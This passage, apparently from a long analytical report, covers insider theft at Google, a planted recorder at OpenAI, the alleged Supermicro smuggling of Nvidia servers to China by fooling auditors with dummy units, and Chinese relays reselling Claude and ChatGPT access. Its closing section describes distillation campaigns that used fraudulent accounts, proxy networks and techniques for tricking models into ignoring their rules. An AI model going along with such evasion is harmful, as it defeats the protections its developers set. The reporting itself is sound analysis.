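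Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who studies Chinese espionage, called Google's handling of insider threats "horrific". Google's security staff pointed to the volume of data their software recorded, which was about six million uploads and downloads a day, or roughly two billion while Ding was copying. If each of his documents counted as one event, they made up about one in 1.7 million of the total. An alarm that wrongly flagged one event in 10,000 would go off 600 times a day, nearly always because of an honest employee.

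This is a reasonable excuse for missing the pasted notes, but not for accepting Ding's word in December, when Google had a named suspect whose laptop and badge were on different continents. The investigator could have checked the rest of his uploads first. As with Williams, the decisive evidence came from outside the company, because the insider had to show somebody what he was offering. Ding advertised it on a stage, which made the evidence unusually easy to find.

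### Overturned convictions and a short sentence

Ding pleaded not guilty. His lawyers argued that the files were personal notes to help him remember his work, and that he had "never used them", passed them on or tried to sell them. They also argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets because Google had not taken reasonable care of them. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reports that they told the jury that more than 160,000 people at Google could open many of the documents, that some carried no confidentiality notice, and that patents had already made some of the information public. Prosecutors replied that the timing of his uploads was incriminating, since he uploaded more documents when potential investors asked for more technical detail.

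The jury rejected the defence's argument about how carefully Google protected its secrets, but the figure of 160,000 is still alarming. The optimistic rate considered earlier was one thief per million people per year. At that rate, a group of 160,000 has about a 15% chance of containing a thief each year and about an 80% chance over ten years.

On 29 January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence on that point, as Reuters reported in *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. He described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer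 Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The theft convictions stand. Prosecutors had relied partly on Ding's application to a Chinese government talent programme and his dealings with state-controlled organisations, but the application and his talks with a state-owned group in Shanghai came in late 2023, months after he had stopped uploading.

Ding faced up to ten years in prison on each theft count. On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay Google nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts the fine at $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) puts it at $25,000. By October he was appealing against his conviction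 (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

Anthony Levandowski stole files on self-driving cars from Google and later worked for Uber. In 2020 a court sentenced him to 18 months in prison and ordered him to pay about $756,000 in restitution, according to the Justice Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of his prison sentence.

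Such penalties are small next to what an engineer might hope to gain. If prison, restitution and lost earnings cost a thief $1 million in total, then by the same calculation as for Williams, a startup stake worth $4 million would make the theft profitable unless the chance of being caught was above 80%. Most startups fail, but even if the stake had only a one in ten chance of being worth that much, the threshold would be about 29%. Both figures are well above the chance of capture that a confident engineer is likely to assume. A short sentence may still have been fair to Ding, since nobody proved he had passed the files on, but it does less to deter other engineers.

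On 19 October 2026 the US government also imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four investment entities connected with MiraclePlus, using the law it had first applied to Operation Zero, the broker that bought from Williams. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) quotes a State Department spokesman calling trade-secret theft a serious threat to national security. The sanctions may make investors ask more questions about founders who promise to rebuild a former employer's technology. MiraclePlus did ask for references, but its method let Ding supply a false one.

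### The recorder in OpenAI's meeting room

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, joined OpenAI in July 2025 and worked on its platform for AI agents. Prosecutors have charged him with one count of using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, which carries a maximum penalty of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November 2026, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026).

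An OpenAI team that looks for listening devices found the recorder on 30 September while sweeping a conference room where executives discussed unreleased research, product plans and dealings with governments. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port behind a television. OpenAI concluded that it had been there for about two days. The recorder's contents were encrypted. Forlini (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*, reports that OpenAI considered the device sophisticated and believed it could transfer data in a way designed to avoid monitoring.

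The room had no camera at the time, but nearby cameras had filmed Alfozan close to it about six times in September, although he had no authority to enter. OpenAI then installed a camera inside. Prosecutors say that on 5 October it recorded him going in and checking behind the television, and that he left a bag elsewhere in the building with his wallet, his identification and a second recorder in it. They also allege that he had used his wife's chatbot account to ask how to build, install and encrypt such a device. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him the same day.

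Forlini considers the employee's visit on 5 October another security failure, because OpenAI had found the first recorder five days earlier. OpenAI says it restricted his access to systems and parts of the office while the FBI investigated, and timed his dismissal to suit the agents. It is unclear whether those restrictions were in place by 5 October. If the footage shows what prosecutors say it does, letting him return also gave them some of their best evidence.

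*Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (ABC News, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it had no indication that the employee had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. In October, neither OpenAI nor the FBI had found evidence that anything leaked. The criminal complaint does not explain what he meant to do with the recordings.

Prosecutors have suggested a connection with Saudi Arabia. They say a member of the Saudi royal family was recruiting Alfozan for a planned AI project and wrote to him in May 2026 that the country needed him more than the United States did, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which relays a WIRED report. They also say the Saudi government originally paid for one-way tickets for his wife and baby, and that a Saudi military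 official rebooked the tickets. His lawyer replied that the official is related to Alfozan's wife by marriage and that she left because of a visa problem.

Judge Alex Tse kept Alfozan in custody on 19 October but on 24 November agreed to release him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. The defence said in a motion that prosecutors had admitted to finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays CNBC. Prosecutors objected that the defence was assuming their investigation was complete. That same day, Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) reported prosecutors' allegation that he had uploaded files to the online storage service Dropbox and photographed confidential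 files.

No buyer or payment for the recordings or the files has come to light. A job offer from abroad is weak evidence of a sale, since many engineers receive one and the employer may want only their skill. But the Ding case illustrates how a job could also serve as payment. If a company hires an engineer for the secrets he brings, it can pay him through an ordinary salary or shares, which leaves investigators no separate transfer to trace.

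### Bribes and the lack of a known case

Criminals do pay staff in other industries for access. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in May 2025 that criminals had paid several customer support contractors or employees outside the United States to copy information from its internal systems. The data included names, addresses, images of identity documents and account balances, but no passwords. The criminals could use these details to pose as Coinbase and persuade customers to hand over their cryptocurrency. They also demanded $20 million from Coinbase to keep the theft quiet. Coinbase refused and offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction.

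Coinbase told the attorney general of Maine that 69,461 people were affected. In its filing with the Commission, it estimated that repairs and repaying defrauded customers would cost $180 million to $400 million, or about $2,600 to $5,800 for each person affected. Coinbase said it had caught some of the staff looking at data without good reason in the preceding months and had dismissed them. It learned only when the extortion demand arrived that these incidents belonged to a single campaign.

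The bribed Coinbase agents held routine jobs that gave them access to something criminals wanted. AI companies have contractors in similar positions, and one of them appears in the later case of Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model. An ordinary support agent is unlikely to be able to copy a model's weights, though, so the Coinbase case is a better guide to the risk that someone will sell customer data or a login than to the risk that someone will steal weights.

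There appears to be no documented case of anyone offering a bribe to staff at a frontier AI company. In the nearest well-known example, a Russian man named Egor Kriuchkov offered an employee at Tesla's Nevada factory $1 million in 2020 to plant malicious software. The employee told Tesla, the FBI listened in on later meetings, and Kriuchkov pleaded guilty. The offer became public because the employee refused and reported it, and prosecutors brought charges.

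Many attempts would leave no such trail. Employees who accept a bribe have reason to hide it, and those who ignore a suspicious message may never mention it. A company that does receive a report can pass it to the police without telling the public. If each attempt had a 10% chance of becoming public, independently of the others, the chance of hearing nothing after k attempts would be 0.9^k, which is 53% for six attempts and about 10% for 22. The lack of a known case is therefore compatible with a handful of attempts and does not rule out twenty. If half of all attempts became public, the lack of a known case would be much stronger evidence that there had been few, because the chance of hearing nothing after four would be only 6%.

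Nobody knows which of these rates is closer to the truth, and a successful bribe is probably less likely to become public than a failed one. The lack of public reports is therefore better evidence against frequent, clumsy approaches than against a few careful ones by a government. AI companies could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how many suspicious approaches their staff report each year, although the count would miss employees who accepted.

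## The servers allegedly diverted to China

The files Ding stole described how to build machines that train AI models. In March 2026 American prosecutors accused three other men of selling such machines. Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded the Californian server maker Supermicro in 1993, allegedly worked with Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, to get servers full of Nvidia chips into China. Sun has pleaded guilty. Liaw denies the charges, which prosecutors have not yet proved at trial.

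### What the rules forbade

Computing power is often what a Chinese developer lacks. Doing harm with chips also takes engineers, electricity and a model to run, but China has plenty of engineers and anyone can download an open-weight model. More chips let a developer train a larger model or run more copies of an existing one.

Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to China. It tightened the rule in October 2023, around the time the alleged scheme began. The indictment concerns Nvidia's H100, H200 and newer B200 chips. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the rules reflect a formal finding that sending such chips to China poses "an unacceptable risk to national security".

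American law generally lets Chinese companies rent chips that stay in data centres abroad. Supermicro needed no permit to sell servers to some of China's neighbours, including Thailand, provided the servers stayed there.

### From American factories to unmarked boxes

Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. The two men allegedly told executives at a Southeast Asian firm, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for the firm's own use. Supermicro often assembled these servers in the United States, shipped them to its site in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The three men allegedly used encrypted messaging apps to discuss quantities, Chinese delivery addresses and ways to hide the scheme.

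Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that most of the servers it ordered went to China, but they give a figure only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth did. That is about $170 million a week, seven times what Company-1 bought in an average week over the two years.

The shipments may have been rushed to beat a deadline. In January 2025 the US government had announced a worldwide licensing system that would cover Thailand and many other countries from 13 May. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Liaw wrote to a Company-1 executive, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" If prosecutors are reading the message correctly, the four months' notice helped to speed up shipments that the system was meant to stop. The Trump administration scrapped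 the system before it took effect.

The messages also suggest that other people's arrests had little effect. In March 2025 the executive sent Liaw an article about accused chip smugglers and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw reassured him and kept asking about orders. When a broker sent Liaw news of more arrests that August, he replied with sobbing emojis and, prosecutors say, carried on.

*US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by The Star, cites unnamed people who identified Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok firm, and said the Chinese technology group Alibaba was among several final customers. Alibaba denies any involvement and says it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Bloomberg could not reach OBON. American authorities have not publicly accused either company, and Reuters could not immediately verify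 the report (The Star, *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026).

### Why the checks failed

Supermicro's compliance staff, whose job was to make sure sales followed the export rules, became suspicious. By mid-2024, Company-1 was Supermicro's 11th-largest customer, and its purchases were growing fast.

| When | Check | What allegedly happened |
|---|---|---|
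| October 2024 | Supermicro paused shipments and began an audit | Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor |
| April 2025 | Compliance staff paused shipments again | They soon lifted the pause. The $510 million of diversions began late that month |
| August 2025 | Supermicro held a stricter audit | Sun and Chang filled warehouses with dummy servers |
| Days later | The Commerce Department asked for a halt to all shipments to Company-1 | The request was still in force in March 2026 |
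| December 2025 | A Commerce Department officer inspected a warehouse | Sun showed him dummies and gave a false name |

The dummies were non-working replicas packed in Supermicro boxes. For the August audit, Sun planned for about 100 workers, forklift drivers, meals and a shuttle bus to the hotel. He later told Liaw that the audit had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw replied, "That's spectacular!" Prosecutors say that Supermicro's auditor spent part of the visit away from the warehouses, at entertainment that Company-1 had paid for. Before the December inspection, cameras filmed Sun and a broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. Sun then introduced himself to the officer as "Michael" from Company-1's law firm.

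The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that the $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, or roughly $31,000 a chip. A server of this type usually holds eight chips, so 2,107 real servers would have been worth about $525 million. Empty cases with the right stickers would have cost a tiny fraction of that.

The auditors were easy to fool because they were counting boxes in a warehouse, where a real server and a replica look much alike. They could have asked where Company-1 was going to run the servers. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server, 80,000 chips need around 120 megawatts, enough to require a very large data centre. Prosecutors say that Company-1 had far too little space to use what it bought. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* describes the alleged use of false lease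 agreements for data-centre space to hide this shortage.

A call to the landlord or the power company might have exposed the leases as fake. Instead, the paperwork came from the customer and the salesmen, who all wanted the deal to go through. A location reported by the chip itself would be harder to fake, which is the idea behind proposed laws on chip tracking.

The compliance staff also had less power than the people they checked. Prosecutors say that Liaw, a co-founder, senior vice-president and board member, worked with Chang to get holds on shipments removed. The inquiry that Williams oversaw at Trenchant had the same weakness. But while Trenchant and Google lost valuable secrets to their insiders, Supermicro earned revenue from each Company-1 order, so even an honest manager would have had a commercial reason to accept weak evidence that the servers were still in Southeast Asia.

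Even a perfect audit in August 2025 could not have stopped servers that had left in May. It could only have stopped later orders, and the Commerce Department's request stopped those within days. The reason for the request is not public.

### What each party stood to gain

Prosecutors say the motive was to increase sales. They have not described a secret payment to Liaw like those the Russian broker made to Williams, and he may not have needed one. *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Liaw owned 2.6% of Supermicro, and The Stack valued that stake at $464 million.

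By a rough estimate, the extra sales might have added about $24 million to the value of Liaw's stake in Supermicro. This assumes that the company kept 5% of the $2.5 billion as profit, or $62.5 million a year for two years, and that investors valued it at 15 times its yearly profit, which would have raised its value by about $940 million. Both the profit margin and the multiple are guesses. The day after prosecutors announced the charges, the shares fell by 33%, a loss of about $150 million on a holding of $464 million. By the same calculation as for Williams, the scheme made financial sense for Liaw only if he thought his chance of being caught was below about 14%, and the prospect of prison would lower that limit further. Bonuses, or a founder's pride in his company's growth, could also have mattered more to him than the value of his shares.

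The brokers probably earned more per server. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. At the lower price, Company-1, the brokers and the shippers would have shared about $255 million, before costs, from the $510 million of servers sent in spring 2025. Selling such chips inside China is legal, so a dealer there runs little risk. The amounts Chang, Sun and Company-1 received are not public.

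### The guilty plea and Supermicro's inquiry

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). His plea was part of a deal with prosecutors, and he will be sentenced in September 2027. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Chang had not appeared in court, although Bloomberg had reported in May that he had pleaded not guilty.

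The plea makes it much harder to doubt that somebody diverted servers to China, but it does not settle whether Liaw directed the scheme. A defendant who has made a deal has a reason to blame others. Liaw's trial was due in November 2026. In June, his lawyer revealed that a grand jury had demanded documents from Supermicro. The lawyer argued that these documents could help the defence, and the judge moved the trial to March 2027. The most serious charge carries up to 20 years in prison.

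Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. In *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang*, Liang (2026) called the company a victim of "elaborate schemes" that had deceived its compliance team. Its independent directors then hired a law firm and forensic accountants to investigate. In August Supermicro (2026) announced that the investigation had found no evidence that any current member of senior management knew of the alleged scheme, and no direct sales of controlled products to "known restricted parties or locations". The company also said that its compliance staff had acted in good faith and that it had dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its rules.

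The findings are worded narrowly. "Current" management excludes Liaw, who had left, and an indirect sale through a Southeast Asian firm that was not on any blacklist would be consistent with the second finding. The company published few details that outsiders could use to judge the rest.

Supermicro's record also gives some reason for caution. An earlier inquiry in 2024 reviewed 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone had tried to evade export controls. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) points out that the alleged scheme was already running at the time. In 2006, Supermicro pleaded guilty to exporting equipment to Iran, in a case involving a distributor in Dubai, and paid about $455,000 in fines and settlements. According to the sentencing memo, the fines were "sufficient to deter other companies from committing similar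 crimes".

Other inquiries are still open. Authorities in Taiwan detained four Supermicro employees for questioning in July 2026, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission has demanded documents about customers. By November, investigators in Manhattan were also looking into Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, and how Supermicro hardware had reached China. Supermicro says Megaspeed was never its customer (Duprey, 2026, *Super Micro Gets Swept Up in Spreading Nvidia Scandal*).

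### How many chips reach China

The best current estimate, from Epoch AI, is that chips equivalent in computing power to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. For the first, it added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. The median result was about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in the Chinese market (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each handles in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then allowed for buyers who arrange their own smuggling.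 The median result was about 700,000.

The first estimate depends most on the share of smuggling that comes to light, which is unknown. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range from 10% to 80%. Across that range, the true total would be between 1.25 and 10 times what investigators and journalists have found.

Two allegations make up nearly 90% of the total, with Supermicro's servers accounting for about 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for about 111,000. The Megaspeed figure is based on the gap between the roughly 136,000 chips the company imported and the 86,000 that Nvidia could find in its data centres. That gap is suspicious, but it does not show where the other chips went. Epoch AI therefore allows the Megaspeed figure to be as low as zero, and the share of the $2.5 billion in Supermicro servers that reached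 China to be as low as half.

Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 at about 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents in total. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method.

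Trade records offer a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Customs figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods changing destination on the way, but a gap of more than $3 billion is hard to explain that way. The trade inside China is also fairly open. CNAS (2025) describes 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces.

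Since Sun's plea, it is no longer tenable to say that there is "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did in 2025, according to CyberScoop. Smaller cases also suggest diversion. In August 2026 Taiwan charged nine people over servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*. Weeks later, American prosecutors accused a California man of sending $300 million of AI servers to China.

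### Whether the buyers are malicious

The controls apply whatever a particular buyer intends. The Commerce Department restricts goods that could add significantly to another country's military strength, and a cluster of chips used to recommend products to shoppers this year could help design weapons or sort surveillance footage next year. Because officials in Washington can't watch how a data centre in China uses its machines, a general ban is reasonable even if most buyers are harmless. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) also points to the group's research on data centres and surveillance in the Uyghur region, where the state's use of technology against its own people is a more immediate worry than a future war.

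Most of the known demand nevertheless looks commercial. Buyers such as Alibaba and Tencent would pay almost any price for AI servers, according to *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* (Chen, 2026). A $120 million order in Epoch AI's list was for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. Such companies want chips for the same reasons as their American competitors. The same dispute arises over Chinese customers who buy access to American models through unauthorised resellers.

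American policy has moved towards the commercial view. In December 2025 the government announced that it would allow some sales to China, including the H200, one of the chips in the indictment (BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* discusses the change). Sellers need a licence, and the government takes 25% of the revenue, as Gizmodo reported. It is difficult for the government to argue that every Chinese owner of an H200 is a danger while it profits from the sales. But licensing lets officials see who the customers are and refuse the worst ones, which they can't do when a broker ships the chips in unmarked boxes.

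Nobody has publicly identified a buyer of Company-1's servers who meant to harm anyone. If the allegations are true, Liaw and Chang broke the law and weakened a policy that both parties in Washington have supported, but that doesn't show they supplied a malicious actor. They also couldn't have ruled that out, since they allegedly sold through several brokers and the chips could be resold in China. If 1% of the chips in Epoch AI's central estimate went to people building weapons or tools of repression, those people would have 6,600 H100-equivalents, worth about $165 million at the roughly $25,000 that an H100 cost in several of the cases.

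Honest customers also suffer when sellers struggle to tell them from smugglers. In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly stopped shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply with new American controls (TechSpot, *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia*). By early December the halt had spread further (Thailand Business News, *Washington Chip Curbs Freeze Global Server Shipments*, 2026). Hospitals, universities and start-ups in those countries now have to wait for chips because smugglers used the region as a route.

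## The resale of Claude and ChatGPT access in China

A Chinese developer who can't get Nvidia chips can still pay to use a model that runs on chips in the United States. Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer Claude or ChatGPT in China, and since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused to serve companies elsewhere that are more than half Chinese-owned. But resellers, who sell access without the companies' permission, openly advertise both products. They need only an ordinary customer account, not the trusted positions that Williams and Ding held.

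Six of the roughly 30 tenants in one office building in Haidian, Beijing's university district, resell access to Claude or ChatGPT, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) cites an October report that the market had expanded rapidly.

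### Suppliers, relays and customers

Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, explains the trade in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (2026). Suppliers collect accounts in bulk, along with their phone numbers and payment cards. A relay, which Chinese developers call a "transfer station", is a server outside China that pools these accounts. It takes a customer's request, forwards it to Anthropic as if it came from one of the accounts, and passes back the answer. The customers include programmers, students, professors, companies and smaller resellers, and they usually pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. Few businesses handle more than one or two steps of this process, so when an AI company shuts one down, the others keep operating and another business soon replaces it.

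Internet scans also suggest that the trade is scattered. Markovic (2026) reported in *80,000 relay servers help users in China* that the security firm Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days, and that its count later passed 80,000. The first 10,867 were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them. Most relays ran one of two free programs by the same developer. The newer program's web page listed 26 commercial sponsors, of which 15 sold access through relays and two sold accounts.

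The relays also break Chinese rules, which require AI services to register and pass a security assessment. Qian says the authorities usually leave small relays alone but that running one becomes riskier as it grows, which may be another reason there are so many relays. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman et al., 2026) argues that the US government already has the tools to go after the sellers.

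### Why access costs so little

AI companies charge for API use by the token, a piece of text that is on average a little shorter than a word. A relay typically charges 1 yuan, or about 14 cents, for tokens that would cost $1 from Anthropic, a discount of 86%. Qian puts the usual discount at 70–90%. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, tracked 49 relays in June and found that the ten cheapest charged 94–98% less than the official price. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or less than 2 cents per dollar of credit.

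Chinese developers explain these prices with the phrase "one fish, three meals", meaning that a relay can make money from the same customer in three ways.

The first is an ordinary markup. Relays get access cheaply through free credit for new accounts, other people's unused allowances, discounts for schools and companies, and flat-rate subscriptions that several customers share. Some accounts cost the relay almost nothing because somebody opened them with stolen payment cards, though Qian could not establish how many.

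Flat-rate plans could explain the usual discount but probably not the largest ones. If a relay shares a $200 monthly plan among its customers and charges them 14 cents on the dollar, it breaks even once they have used about $1,430 worth of tokens at official prices. At 2 cents, they would have to use $10,000 worth. One plan is unlikely to allow that much use, so the cheapest relays presumably have free or stolen accounts, or some other income.

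The second source of income is cheating. The customer pays for Anthropic's best model, but the relay sends the request to a cheaper one and relabels the answer. Relays may also bill for more tokens than the job should need. When a relay switches a customer between accounts, for example, the customer loses Anthropic's discount on text that the model has recently processed. Qian notes that outsiders can't easily tell whether a relay does this on purpose. Either way, the advertised discount is misleading, because a relay that charges 86% less per token but bills for twice as many is only 72% cheaper.

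The third is the reported but unverified sale of customers' logs. Every request and answer passes through the relay's server, where the operator can keep a copy. Logs of programmers at work would be valuable for training a model because they show long attempts at real tasks and which solutions a person accepted. Several Chinese developers say the markup only brings in customers and the profit comes from the logs. But Qian could not confirm that operators systematically collect and sell them, or find out who buys them.

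The indirect evidence that operators sell customers' logs is thin. Collections of Claude's reasoning with no clear origin circulate on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, but anyone with an account could have made them. Markovic says the newer relay program includes a feature for auditing prompts, which suggests that operators can read what customers write but not that they sell it. Later in the same article, Qian goes further and says that customers' data "demonstrably enters downstream markets". Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, also treats the log sales as fact but seems to rely on Qian.

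### Testing what relays deliver

There is better evidence about whether relays cheat by serving models other than the ones they advertise. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), most of them at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, investigated this in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They searched the code published with 2,113 conference papers for relay addresses, then looked for other projects that used the same addresses. They found 17 services that 187 papers had used. People with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services.

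The researchers tested only three of the 17 relays in depth, between September and December 2025, though Qian writes that they audited all 17. They put the same questions to the official APIs and to the three relays, using eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The largest gap was on questions from American medical licensing exams. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 83.82% right through the official API and about 37.00% through the relays.

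Qian cites this result as evidence of swapping, but the relays may have been using the right model. The researchers also "fingerprinted" each relay's model by comparing its answers to a set of test questions with those of known models, and all three matched Gemini 2.5 Flash. They suggest that the relays may have cut the model's reasoning time to save money, which would serve a customer with a medical question just as badly as swapping the model.

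The fingerprints are stronger evidence that the relays swapped in other models. Each of the three relays sold all eight models, and 11 of the 24 combinations failed the fingerprint test. When the researchers tried the test on models they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of the correctly labelled ones. At that rate, 24 tests would produce about one false alarm. The mix of combinations that failed was strange, though.

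| Sold as | Fingerprint matched | Relays | Apparent substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model | 2 | Weaker |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, which skips the long reasoning | 2 | Weaker |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model | 1 | Weaker |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model | 1 | Weaker |
| DeepSeek-Chat | An earlier version of the same model | 1 | Older |
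| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | Newer |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | 1 | Stronger |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | 1 | Stronger |

In four of the 11 cases, the customer apparently got a newer or stronger model, which is odd if the relay was trying to cheat. Those relays may have used whatever accounts they had available, or the fingerprints may have been wrong. The GPT-5 result is also puzzling, because the two relays scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official API on a mathematics competition, and a model as small as GLM-4-9B should have done far worse. The fingerprinting method may be better at detecting a substitution than at identifying the replacement.

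It is unclear how far these results apply to the relays Qian describes. None of the eight models was Claude, and two of the relays charged the official price or slightly more, rather than a deeply discounted one, for models they had apparently swapped. But *KBF* (2026) later compared 28 models on six platforms with the official versions and also found discrepancies in seven, mostly expensive ones. A relay can use the real model for some requests and a substitute for others, as *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) points out, so passing one test doesn't prove that a relay is honest.

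Cheating has one accidental benefit for safety. A malicious actor who pays for a frontier model may get a small open-weight one instead.

### The distillation reports

The best-known customers of these relays are Chinese AI companies that allegedly train their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to train competing models this way. Distillation is often legitimate in other cases. For example, Black Forest Labs distilled its own image generator into smaller versions (CNAS, 2026).

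In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation, which means training their own models on Claude's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. One network that resold access ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

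The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic says it noticed variations on one request arriving tens of thousands of times across accounts. It attributed the campaigns to the three companies with "high confidence", using internet addresses, data attached to the requests and sometimes other firms' observations. Outsiders can't check the attribution because Anthropic, which competes with these companies, did not publish the underlying records.

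On 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent federal agencies a memo about "industrial-scale" distillation by foreign entities based mainly in China. The office claimed that these entities used coordinated proxy accounts and techniques for tricking models into ignoring their rules, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. The memo named no companies, according to Defense One (2026).

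The warning seems to have had little immediate effect. Uren reports that in June, Anthropic told members of Congress that operators linked to Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That is more than all three earlier campaigns together. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and two others. It describes distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and says the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

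Qian argues that Anthropic's February report and the White House memo both misunderstand the market. In Qian's view, they treat the proxy networks as a way for a few AI companies to extract American models, when most people who buy from relays want a better or cheaper coding assistant. Qian relies on public discussion, desk research and informal conversations, but some of Anthropic's own findings are consistent with this account. Anthropic describes a network that mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, which means that some of the network's customers were not involved in the distillation.

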